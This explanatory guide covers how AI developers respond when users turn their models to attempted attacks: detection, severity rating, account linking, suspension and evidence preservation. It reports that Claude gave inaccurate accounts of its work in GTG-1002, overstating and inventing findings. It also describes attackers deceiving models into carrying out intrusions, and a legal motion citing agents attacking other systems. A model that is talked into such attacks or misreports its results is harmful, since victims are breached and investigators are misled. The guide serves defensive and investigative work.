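# Incident response when an AI developer discovers that its model aided an attempted attack

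## What this kind of incident is and what the response must achieve

Incident response is the organised work of finding a harmful event, limiting the damage, repairing what it broke and learning from it. Computer security teams have practised it for decades, mostly against intruders in their own networks. AI developers, the companies that train models and run the services through which people use them, now need a version of it for when they discover that someone has used their model in an attempted attack. An attempted attack is a deliberate effort to harm people, property or computer systems, such as a network intrusion, shooting, bombing or poisoning, whether or not it succeeds.

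A model's role in such an attack varies widely. Researchers found that Anthropic's model Claude executed thousands of commands on government networks for an unknown hacker (Schneier, *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*). After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, attention turned to what ChatGPT had told the suspect. OpenAI maintains that its chatbot gave factual answers of a kind found all over the public internet (Fortune, 2026). Intruders using the SesameOp malware controlled infected machines through an OpenAI service but barely used the models (Microsoft, 2025). A developer rarely knows at the outset what role its model played.

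### How it differs from a data breach

In a data breach, an outsider gets at information that a company holds, and the company is a victim along with its customers. When a user turns a model to an attack, the attacker is a customer logged in to a service that is running normally, and the developer's systems may be intact. The victim is usually a stranger who has no contract with the developer and no reason to expect to hear from it. The best evidence is a private conversation that the developer holds but is mostly expected not to read or use.

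Existing definitions of an incident fit this case imperfectly. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), better known as SP 800-61 revision 3. It defines an incident as anything that unlawfully endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or any violation of law or acceptable use policies. A user who plans an attack with a chatbot breaks the developer's rules on use, so the case qualifies, although all seven examples in the guidance are attacks on computers, networks or accounts.

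Definitions written for AI depend on harm instead. *Responding to AI Incidents*, by Bruder, Lilley and Driscoll, compares NIST's wording with that of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and the EU's AI Act. Under the OECD definition, an AI system's development, use or malfunction must lead to harm or something comparable, such as disruption of critical infrastructure. A "serious incident" under the Act must lead to death, serious damage or a breach of fundamental rights. A plot that fails, or that police stop in time, would arguably meet neither definition. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security organisation, found no widely accepted definition. OWASP's own definition is broad enough to include misuse, but its guidance on particular events covers attacks on AI systems, their supply chains and model providers, with no chapter for a provider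 whose user is the attacker.

As Bruder and colleagues point out, the label a company puts on an event affects who responds, which plan they follow and which legal duties apply. If a developer files attempted attacks under content moderation, they will go to people whose job is to close accounts, and possibly nobody will think about the evidence or the target. An attempted attack should therefore trigger a full response whether or not it causes harm.

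### An example case

An invented incident, called the example case here, illustrates the difficulties. On day 0, a California developer's automated systems flag a consumer account in Germany. Over the previous 50 days, the user has had 40 conversations with the model about breaking into a Canadian hospital's network, and has written about wanting people there to die. The model refused some requests and answered others. Ten days before the flag, the user deleted 12 conversations. The same payment card is linked to a second account, which uses the model through a business customer whose contract forbids the developer from storing what the customer's users write. Nobody knows of a successful intrusion.

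### How a case comes to light

The example case begins with the developer's own flag, an automated signal that a conversation or account may break the usage rules. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Classifiers and other tools flag activity, and trained staff read it in context (human review). They then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case for deeper investigation, which can end in a report to the police. A Florida woman's arrest in autumn 2026 seems to have followed this path. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) cites an arrest report saying that Claude's safety systems flagged alleged threats against a sheriff's office, people reviewed them and law enforcement became involved. Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026) says the woman now faces a second-degree felony charge. Anthropic had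 not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK reported it.

A flag can leave the developer more time than any other route of discovery, because the attack may not have happened yet. But the developer does not know how much time is left. In the example case, the user had a 50-day head start, and the developer cannot tell from the flag whether the intrusion is a fantasy or is planned for tonight.

When police make an enquiry, they already have a suspect or a crime, and legal procedure determines how quickly the developer responds. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) asks US authorities for a subpoena or court order before it discloses account details, and for a warrant before it discloses the content of conversations. If it receives a valid request to preserve data, it does so for up to 90 days, and for another 90 if the request is renewed. Without such a request, routine deletion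 may continue, so the most urgent deadline is often the date when the logs (the stored records of what the user and the model did) will be deleted. Emergency requests are much faster. Police ask for data without a court order, saying that life is in danger, and the developer has to judge that claim itself.

This route is getting busier. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from 224, 75 and 10 in the previous half-year. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten earlier emergency requests. The totals do not separate attacks from other matters, so they indicate little beyond workload.

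A developer may also learn of an attack from a victim or a security firm. Microsoft's incident responders found the SesameOp backdoor in July 2025 while helping an organisation whose network the intruders had occupied for several months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Assistants API Exploited in 'SesameOp' Backdoor*. They passed their findings to OpenAI, which disabled an access key and the account behind it. In the Mexican case, the attack was found by researchers who were not working for the victim. Claims Journal (2026) reports that they worked for the security firm Gambit and came upon the attacker's Claude conversations while looking for traces of what hackers were doing online. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts. A developer that hears of an attack this way has to assume that the intruder is still inside someone's network. It also has to work back from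 a technical trace to a person, using logs that may no longer cover the start of the attack.

A developer that first learns of an attack from the news can no longer prevent it, but the search for accomplices, further targets and other accounts is still urgent. After learning of the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI looked for an account that might belong to the suspect and gave what it found to the police, according to the company's statement in the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter*. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

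The developer may also come under investigation. A year after the Florida shooting, the state opened a criminal inquiry into whether OpenAI bears responsibility for it. The state's demands included internal training materials on threats, policies on reporting crime and the dates of any policy changes, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Staff who handle a case should expect outsiders to compare their decisions later with the rules in force at the time.

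### What the developer can see

However the developer learns of the attempt, its next step depends on how the user accessed the model. The developer can see the most when the user was on a consumer chat service. It has the account, the payment details and the text of the conversations, so reviewers can examine the user's behaviour over time as well as the flagged message. The main gap is anything the user has deleted.

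Businesses usually connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, or API. OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs of this traffic for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where it is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. If the user in the example case had spent the 50 days on such an account, and nobody had acted to preserve the logs, the first 20 days of text would be gone by day 0. The developer also may not know which of the business's users typed a given request, because its contract is with the business.

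Under zero data retention, which covers the second account in the example case, the developer does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that under the monitoring system OpenAI is introducing, its staff learn the category and severity of an alert, and the customer chooses whether to share anything more. Zero data retention does not cover account and billing data, which contain none of the customer's content, so a payment card can point to an account whose conversations nobody at the developer can read. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for a customer, after written notice, if investigating or preventing severe risks reasonably requires it. From then on it may keep and read what its classifiers flag, but it cannot read earlier conversations unless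 the business kept its own copy.

Developers have disagreed about whether to offer their strongest models without retaining customers' prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default of keeping them for at least 30 days for those models, and AWS, a cloud company that resells Claude, required customers to permit data sharing with Anthropic before they could use two of the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. OpenAI accepts that premise, but its answer is software that looks for patterns across exchanges without showing the text to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covered the software in August.

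The two positions have since moved closer. Anthropic is letting eligible customers use zero data retention for a limited time, until they can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Flags will then go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic will need to read the conversation. This improves privacy, but the only people able to read what an attacker wrote may work for a bank or a software firm, and may never have reported a threat to the police.

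When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't see that use, and has no account to ban or log to search. Unless another company hosts the model and keeps records, the developer learns of an attack from police, a victim or the press.

### The stages of the response

NIST's previous guidance, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson and colleagues replace it with six Functions because the cycle suited a time when incidents were rare and usually over in a day or two. Incidents now happen often and can take weeks or months to resolve, so organisations should share lessons as they find them. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation.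 Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself, and the Improvement category within Identify collects lessons from all six Functions.

| NIST stage | In ordinary cybersecurity | After misuse of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Govern, Identify, Protect | Set policy and roles, learn the legal duties, keep logs | Settle in advance who may ban a user or call the police, and what the logs must hold |
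| Detect | Monitor systems, analyse odd events, declare an incident | Raise and review the flag, look for linked accounts, decide that this is an attempted attack |
| Respond | Triage, investigate, preserve evidence, contain, notify | Judge the danger to life, save the logs, cut off access, inform police and regulators, warn the target and other developers |
| Recover | Restore systems, check them, write an after-action report | Correct the safeguard that let answers through, reinstate anyone banned by mistake, write the report |
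| Improvement | Feed lessons back at any time | Adjust flags and review criteria while the case is still open |

Guidance written for ordinary cybersecurity incidents is useful here, but it doesn't fit in every respect. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival and suggest factors for ranking them, including the importance of the asset, the effect on data and how easily the organisation can recover. Their examples don't include danger to human life, which has to come first here. They also note that most malware incidents will not end in prosecution, so teams may skip the formal chain of custody (the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it). A developer looking at a threat to a hospital should assume that the case will be prosecuted and keep that record. Containment differs the most. A company with an intruder can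 isolate its own machines, but a developer can only close its own service, and a banned user keeps every answer already given and can go to another model.

### Duties that conflict

The first purpose of the response is to keep people alive, which favours acting early and telling many people. In the example case, that would mean calling the police and the hospital on day 0, before anyone knows whether the user could break into anything.

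Privacy is a reason to wait before contacting the police. People write to chatbots about violence out of fear or anger, for fiction, or to make sense of the news, and a mistaken report can bring armed officers to the door of someone who did nothing. OpenAI notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The German user explicitly wished for deaths, but the developer cannot tell whether the risk is imminent because 12 conversations were deleted and it cannot read a second account.

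That user may also become a defendant, with a right to a fair process. If a developer hands over 40 conversations on its own initiative, no court has considered the request, as one would have for a warrant. The developer also chooses what to hand over, and the prospect of a case like Florida's gives it a motive to highlight the model's refusals and pass over its answers. A complete and unaltered record protects the defendant from selective disclosure and the developer from suspicion of it.

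Warning others also carries risks. The hospital needs to know which weaknesses the user asked about, and other developers need indicators, which are technical traces, such as an address or account name, that help them recognise the same person. But a warning detailed enough to help a defender may also show the next attacker which requests the model will answer. If the user learns of the warning before police have secured the devices, more than 12 conversations may disappear.

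## The first hours: confirming the misuse, finding its extent and stopping it

The developer has to settle these conflicts within hours, with incomplete facts and often without knowing the user's real name. It opens a case and puts one person in charge. Staff then read the flagged material in context, rate how serious it is, look for the user's other accounts and cut off access. These steps overlap in practice, and a team that finishes each one before starting the next will probably be too slow.

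### Opening the case

A reviewer who suspects preparation for an attack should open a case at once, not just leave a note on the account. The case is a single file that records when the activity was flagged, the accounts involved, the names of everyone who has read the material, and each decision with its reasons.

One named person, the incident lead, makes the decisions. The lead needs the power to suspend any account, even a large customer's, without asking the sales team, and needs a deputy for nights and weekends. Lawyers and investigators advise the lead but should not each have a veto, because waiting for all of them to agree would delay urgent action, especially at night.

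In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that managers chose only to ban the account. OpenAI replies that the conversations justified a ban but did not meet its higher internal threshold for a report, and it denies that particular executives took part. The Korean lawyer Jeong (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, argues that the main question before the courts is what the company decided after it saw the danger. Jeong advises companies to settle in advance who decides and by what criteria, and to record the reasons and approvals in a form that nobody can change later.

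### Reading the flag in context

A flag may rest on a single message, which is seldom enough to judge by. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risk that emerges over time through subtle or evolving cues. A reviewer should therefore also read the surrounding conversations, including early ones in which the user may have explained their interest in the subject. The reviewer should look for an innocent explanation and test whether it holds up.

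Fiction is often the easiest innocent explanation to recognise. A novelist needs a scene to convince readers but rarely needs the method to work, and the questions tend to follow the plot. There is more reason for concern when the user stops mentioning the characters but keeps asking technical questions, or when the building in the story has a real building's address. People who are frightened by the news, or studying it, mostly ask about attacks that have already happened, so a question about a real place and a date next week is harder to explain that way.

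Research is harder to judge, because a real scientist at a real institution may still be doing dangerous work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Two of the cases concerned venoms and toxins, where the same methods could produce a painkiller or a poison. Anthropic's classifier let most of that work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic also observes that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user. Skilled users make each request look plausible, so a reviewer who waits for stated malice will mostly catch unskilled users.

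In those cases, much of the useful evidence lay outside any single request. One grant application appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was planned for a military institute. Another user told the model to keep the identity of a toxin vague in progress reports. A reviewer can check the institution, the country the account actually connects from, and whether the user is hiding something from their funders.

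Authorised security testing looks just like an intrusion, because companies pay testers to break into their networks, so a reviewer has to check whether the tester had permission. A genuine tester should have a written agreement that names the systems and the dates, and the reviewer can call the client on a number found independently. A user's claim in the chat that the work is authorised should count for very little. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue with work that attackers might also do. In the example case, asking the hospital whether it had hired a tester would also warn it, so the lead has to decide whether to ask and whether to warn at the same time.

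The reading needs a time limit. If two trained people still disagree after an hour, the lead should rate the case on the evidence available. The rate of false flags matters more for the later decision whether to contact the police than for a suspension, which the developer can undo.

### Rating severity

The rating depends on four things:

- **Intent:** whether the user appears to want to cause harm, and to whom.
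- **Capability:** whether the user has the skill, money, access or materials to do it.
- **Closeness in time:** whether the attack could be under way, or could happen within days.
- **What the model supplied:** whether it refused, repeated common knowledge, gave help the user could not easily have found, or carried out part of the attack itself.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic published a scoring method for network attacks that addresses part of this problem. Their AI Risk Enablement Score runs from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the threat, including how clear the intent is, how skilled the user seems and how the user avoids detection. Up to 35 more reflect how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. The last 30 are for actual or potential impact. The total places each user in one of four tiers, from low to critical.

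Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were only weakly related to the score. The user's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the number of different attack techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network, was a much better marker. The 54 users who had the model help with it averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole group. Part of the gap may be built in, because impact counts towards the score, but it still suggests that it is useful for a reviewer to ask early whether the user is already inside somebody's network.

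The score covers only cyber activity, so it offers little help with a shooting or a poisoning. It also doesn't separately measure how soon an attack could happen, which a developer needs to know in the first hours of a live case.

The scale below is an illustration, not an established standard. The deadlines run from the moment the lead sets the rating.

| Level | Typical facts | Action | Deadline |
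|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Fiction, study, verified testing, or anger with no plan | Close the case or warn the user, and record why | 3 working days |
| 2. Moderate | Unclear purpose, or hostile intent with no sign of means or preparation | Limit answers on the dangerous subject, get a second review, check for other accounts | 24 hours |
| 3. High | Clear intent and real preparation, but good reason to think the attack is not close | Suspend the accounts, start a full investigation, consider telling police and the target | 4 hours to suspend, 24 hours for the rest |
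| 4. Critical | An attack under way, or a credible danger to life that may be close | Suspend the accounts, decide whether to tell police and the target, keep the team working day and night | 1 hour to suspend, 2 hours for the decisions |

The lead should not average the four factors. A credible plan to kill people this week is critical even if the model refused every request, because the user can look for help elsewhere. What the model supplied can raise the rating but should never lower it. Otherwise a developer could persuade itself that a case is minor because its safeguards worked.

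When nobody knows how close an attack is, the lead should assume it is close and set a time to reassess. This will produce some false alarms. A mistaken suspension is tolerable because an innocent user loses a few hours or days of service, but a visit from armed police can do much more harm. A critical rating should therefore prompt a decision about whether to involve the police, without making that decision automatic.

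### Finding the other accounts

To find related accounts, an investigator usually starts with the details a user has to supply, such as a payment card, phone number or email address, and the internet addresses the account connects from, then compares behaviour. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a large-scale example, in which AI companies covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models. They weren't trying to hurt anyone, but they hid much as attackers do. Anthropic's investigators matched internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and the infrastructure behind them. One set of accounts stood out for its identical patterns of use, common payment methods and coordinated timing. In some of the campaigns, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

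Outsiders can also supply the first clue. A tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to an account that was producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic.

A link between accounts gives investigators a lead but doesn't prove guilt. Thousands of people may share a university's internet address, and criminals use stolen cards. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work. Another account, used to produce a worrying grant application on viruses related to smallpox, turned out to belong to a reseller and to be shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers.

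Sometimes the account holder is a victim. Software connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password, and thieves look for these keys. Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. To the developer, that traffic appears to come from the key's owner. The developer should cancel the key and call the owner, who probably has an intruder in their systems.

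This search matters because banning a single account often does little to stop the misuse. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had connected to a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A lone attacker needs only one spare account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter had.

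Developers therefore try to ban the person or organisation behind the accounts. OpenAI may ban a banned user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic attributes networks of resold accounts to an organisation where it can. It may also require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and those who fail lose access. But identity checks have weaknesses. One criminal group in Anthropic's report tricked people into completing genuine checks on other services, then took over the verified sessions.

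A person can still attempt an attack after being completely banned. When the user is a teenager, a parent may be able to intervene in ways a developer cannot. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reported that OpenAI would alert parents with linked accounts when their children broke its rules on violence.

### The GTG-1002 investigation

The best-documented example of this work is the case Anthropic calls GTG-1002. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after sustained activity triggered its detection systems. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work and had it carry out most stages of the intrusions with widely available security tools.

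Anthropic's threat intelligence team spent about ten days mapping the operation. The attackers had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the team confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During those ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. The team used Claude extensively to analyse the data, which was probably the only practical way to get through so much of it quickly.

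Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It inferred this from the speed, volume and pattern of requests in its logs, and did not measure what the attackers did elsewhere. People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In its shorter announcement of the same title (2025), Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The announcement originally gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

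Investigators also had to be careful with the model's own account of events. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. This hindered the attackers, but it also means a developer cannot simply count the successes recorded in its logs. Somebody has to confirm each suspected breach, ideally with the organisation concerned. A developer may also miss real breaches, because it sees only what passed through its own model.

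Guru and colleagues later gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users had used a similar number. It stood out because the software around the model let Claude link many stages of an attack with little supervision. A reviewer who judged the case by its list of techniques could have put it in the wrong queue.

MITRE, an organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, has since added the campaign to its public database. Its entry describes the attackers more cautiously, as likely connected to China. The entry draws on Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation, and some security researchers have criticised how little evidence Anthropic published. Anthropic also hasn't given dates for the individual bans, so outsiders cannot tell how much the attackers did during the ten days of mapping.

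### Ban now, or watch for a while?

If the developer bans accounts as it finds them, the first ban alerts the attacker, who may stop using or delete the others before investigators find them. Leaving an account open for a while could reveal accomplices, targets or the date of a planned attack. It also keeps the user on a service where someone is monitoring them.

Anthropic's own cases offer some support for watching. It caught one of the campaigns to copy Claude, by the Chinese company MiniMax, while it was still running, and so got an unusually full view of the operation, from collecting the answers to launching the finished model. In the virology case, later activity showed that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal, but Anthropic had already banned the accounts and saw this activity because the operator came back. The MiniMax campaign threatened a company's business and, Anthropic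 argues, national security over a longer period, but taking another day to investigate it put no lives at immediate risk.

The argument against watching is mostly about speed. Portland State University's *Incident Response* says that every minute an attacker remains active adds exposure. AI now lets attackers do more in that time. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. If a developer had watched until the next morning, the whole attack could have been over before it acted. The developer would also have been knowingly helping the attackers, which would be very hard to defend to a victim.

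The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* lists the considerations that NIST's older guidance gave for choosing how to contain an attack, including possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, the time and resources required, how effective the measure would be and how long it would last. When the possible damage includes a threat to life, it nearly always favours cutting off access. The need to preserve evidence gives less reason to wait than it seems to, because the developer can copy the logs before it bans anyone. A ban does, however, lose the evidence that the user's further activity would have produced.

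The developer has options between banning the user and doing nothing. It can suspend the account without deleting it, much as Portland State University advises security teams to isolate a machine and capture its data before removing the intruder. It can also let the conversation continue but withhold dangerous help. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) describes OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT to answer more cautiously when recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and to end some chats in which the user fixates on it. Such limits suit moderate cases, where a ban might be unfair, but are riskier in serious ones because a model that has already given this user harmful answers may do so again.

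Immediate suspension should therefore be the default for high and critical cases. The lead may leave an account open only if there is no sign of danger to life or of an intrusion in progress, the model has stopped giving useful help, and someone who can cut access is watching in real time. The lead should record the reason and limit the exception to a set number of hours. If nobody can watch overnight, the lead should suspend the account before staff go home.

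### The example case on day 0

The German user's stated wish for deaths makes the intent serious. The user's capability is unclear, but the model answered some of the requests. The timing is unknown, so under the rule for missing facts the lead rates the case critical for now and will review the rating at the end of the day.

The flag arrives at 09:00 in California, which is 18:00 in Germany. The first six actions are:

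1. **09:10:** The reviewer opens a case, and the incident lead on duty takes charge.
2. **09:15 to 10:00:** Two reviewers read the available conversations, while an investigator searches for linked accounts and finds the second one through the payment card.
3. **10:00:** The lead sets the rating at critical and writes down the reasons, including what nobody knows yet.
4. **10:10:** An engineer copies the available records for both accounts before anyone changes them.
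5. **10:30:** The lead suspends the consumer account and blocks new accounts on the same card. A colleague calls the business customer and asks it to suspend the second user and keep any records it has.
6. **10:45:** The lead gives the file to the staff who will decide, by noon, whether to contact the police and the hospital.

The suspension notice names the rule that the user broke and explains how to appeal. It does not mention the hospital, the second account or what the reviewers read. If the user appeals, the same team should handle it, because the appeal may contain an innocent explanation or a clue about what the user plans to do next.

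## Preserving the evidence

The copy the engineer makes at 10:10 on day 0 may become the only full record of the conversation between the user and the model. The suspension locks the user out at 10:30, and from then on the developer alone decides what is kept. German police, the Canadian hospital, a regulator, a defence lawyer and the developer's own engineers may all need the record, for different reasons and in some cases years later.

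### What to save

A saved copy of the chat as the user saw it records only part of what happened. A business may have given the model hidden instructions, a filter may have replaced an answer, or the model may have searched the web or run a program before it replied. The developer's own decisions are evidence too, because a court may ask what its staff knew and when.

| What to save | What it helps to establish |
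|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs together, in order, with refusals and regenerated answers | What the user asked for and what the user received |
| System instructions (hidden text that sets the model's behaviour) and the user's own settings | Whether somebody had changed how the model normally responds |
| Uploaded files and images | What the user already knew or possessed |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the model acted on a real system or only described how to |
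| Stored reasoning (text the model produces before its answer) | How the model interpreted the request, though this text can differ from what actually produced the answer |
| Model version, safeguard versions and sampling settings | Which system gave the answer, and how to set up a later test |
| Flag scores, including low ones | Why the flag came when it did and not earlier |
| Account, device, connection and payment data | Who was probably typing |
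| Reviewers' notes, and the time and author of every decision | What staff knew, and how quickly they acted |

*Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), an internet standards document known as RFC 3227, advises investigators to collect too much rather than too little when in doubt, but not to intrude on people's privacy without strong justification. A developer can do both by collecting all the data from accounts it has good reason to connect to the case and leaving out accounts whose only link is something like a shared university internet address.

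### The order of collection

Brezinski and Killalea's main rule is to start with whatever will disappear soonest. On an ordinary computer, that means copying the contents of memory before the files on the disk, and leaving archive tapes until last. They also tell investigators to collect first and analyse later. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (SP 800-86, 2006) recommends also considering how valuable each source is likely to be and how much effort it takes to get.

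The evidence most easily lost is usually from a task that is still running. An agent may be working on a temporary machine whose files are deleted when the session ends, and suspending the account may end the session. If nobody is in immediate danger, the developer should copy those files before suspending the account. If an intrusion is in progress, the developer should cut access even if the files are lost.

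The engineer should next save records that are due to be deleted, such as chats that the user has deleted but the service has not yet erased, and API logs near the end of their retention period. The engineer should then record the current versions of the model, its instructions and its filters, because a routine update could replace any of them the same day. Ordinary conversations and account details are less urgent. Payment records can usually wait, since companies keep them for years for accounting.

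In the example case, the reviewers start reading 55 minutes before the engineer copies anything. Someone has to read the material to recognize it as evidence, but the developer could close this gap by automatically saving a snapshot of the account whenever a reviewer opens a case.

### Copies and hashes

NIST's guide mostly assumes that the evidence is on a physical disk. An investigator connects the disk through a write-blocker, a device that stops the computer from changing the disk's contents, and makes a bit-for-bit copy. They store one master copy and work on another.

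To preserve its logs, an AI developer can export them. An engineer runs a query that selects the records of the account used in the attempted attack and writes them to files. A bit-for-bit copy of the logs isn't practical, because they sit in databases spread across many machines and millions of people are adding to them at that moment. NIST warns that nobody can validate a bit-for-bit copy of a whole device in use, because its contents keep changing. An export leaves out anything the query doesn't select, so the engineer should also save the query, the time it ran and the number of records it returned. The master copy of the export then goes into write-once storage, where even an administrator can't alter or delete it before a set date.

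A cryptographic hash lets anyone check later that a copy of a file has not changed. It is a short string that a computer calculates from the file. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. Under the common method SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The full hash has 64 characters however long the file is, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. NIST's guide still describes MD5 and SHA-1 as the usual methods, but researchers have since produced pairs of different files with matching hashes under each, so neither is suitable now.

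The guide's procedure is to hash the original, copy it, hash the copy, and then hash the original again to show that the copying did not alter it. With an export, the engineer can hash each file as soon as the query has written it. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since somebody first calculated the hash, not that the export was complete or the log was right. An insider who can replace both the file and the hash can also defeat the check, so the developer should send the list of hashes to someone outside the company, such as its law firm, on the same day.

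### The chain of custody

Brezinski and Killalea's "Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving" recommends that the chain of custody show who discovered and collected the evidence, where and when they did so, who handled or examined it, who held it and when, how they stored it, and how each transfer took place. NIST suggests making one person the custodian. ISO/IEC 27037, a 2012 international standard on handling digital evidence, calls for work that an outsider could audit, repeat and find justified. For example, a second engineer who runs the same query on the preserved records should get the same files.

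The evidence in these cases is digital, so maintaining custody mostly means tracking access to it. The developer's systems should record every time someone opens, copies or exports the material, including when the reviewers first read it. If investigators use a model to summarise the logs, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case, they should store the summary apart from the evidence, because it is analysis and may contain mistakes.

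The first entries in the example case could look like this:

| Time (UTC) | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 17:15 | Reviewers 1 and 2 | Opened the consumer account's conversations |
| 18:10 | Engineer A | Exported the records of both accounts, saved the query and hashed each file |
| 18:20 | Engineer B | Recalculated the hashes; all matched |
| 18:25 | Engineer A | Moved the master copy to write-once storage and sent the hashes to outside lawyers |
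| 19:05 | Investigator | Opened the working copy |

The log uses UTC, the international reference time, because the people involved work in different time zones. In winter, the flag comes at 17:00 UTC. A message logged at 23:30 without a time zone could fall on either of two dates in Germany, and an alibi might depend on the date. Brezinski and Killalea also tell investigators to note any error in the system's clock and to be prepared to testify, perhaps years later, about everything they did.

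### The legal hold

Automatic deletion can destroy records within hours, before anyone has copied them. A legal hold suspends ordinary deletion for records relevant to a legal matter. In US civil cases, the duty to preserve these records starts when a party can reasonably foresee litigation, which may be long before anyone files a suit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can order measures to repair the harm if irreplaceable electronic records are lost because a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to assume that they were unfavourable to that party, or even decide the case against it.

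The Florida State University shooting shows how soon litigation can become foreseeable. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six. OpenAI told WPTV that it learned of the shooting in late April, then linked an account to the suspect and alerted the police. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation of the company in early April 2026 and a criminal investigation within two weeks.

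Once OpenAI's staff had linked an account to the suspect in a double killing, they could expect a murder trial in which the conversations would matter, and a claim against the company. One widow's lawyer did announce a planned suit, alleging that the gunman had been in "constant communication" with ChatGPT, according to MCAC's *Lawsuit planned against ChatGPT over alleged link to accused FSU gunman*. The right day to stop deleting the account's data was therefore the day the staff made the link. Waiting for the state's subpoena would have delayed the hold by about a year. OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly when it stopped deletion, and there is no sign that it lost any of the records.

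The criminal subpoena also shows how wide a hold has to be. The Florida Attorney General's Office demanded policies and training materials going back to 1 March 2024, more than a year before the shooting. It also demanded organisation charts for three separate dates, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and the company's public statements about the attack. Prosecutors had already reviewed the conversations, and none of the items demanded was a chat log, so a hold limited to the suspect's account would not have preserved any of them.

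On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a Highlands County court. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that on 28 September the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to bar minors from ChatGPT. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's own agents attacked other organisations' systems, so a legal hold covering only one shooting would by then have been far too narrow. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

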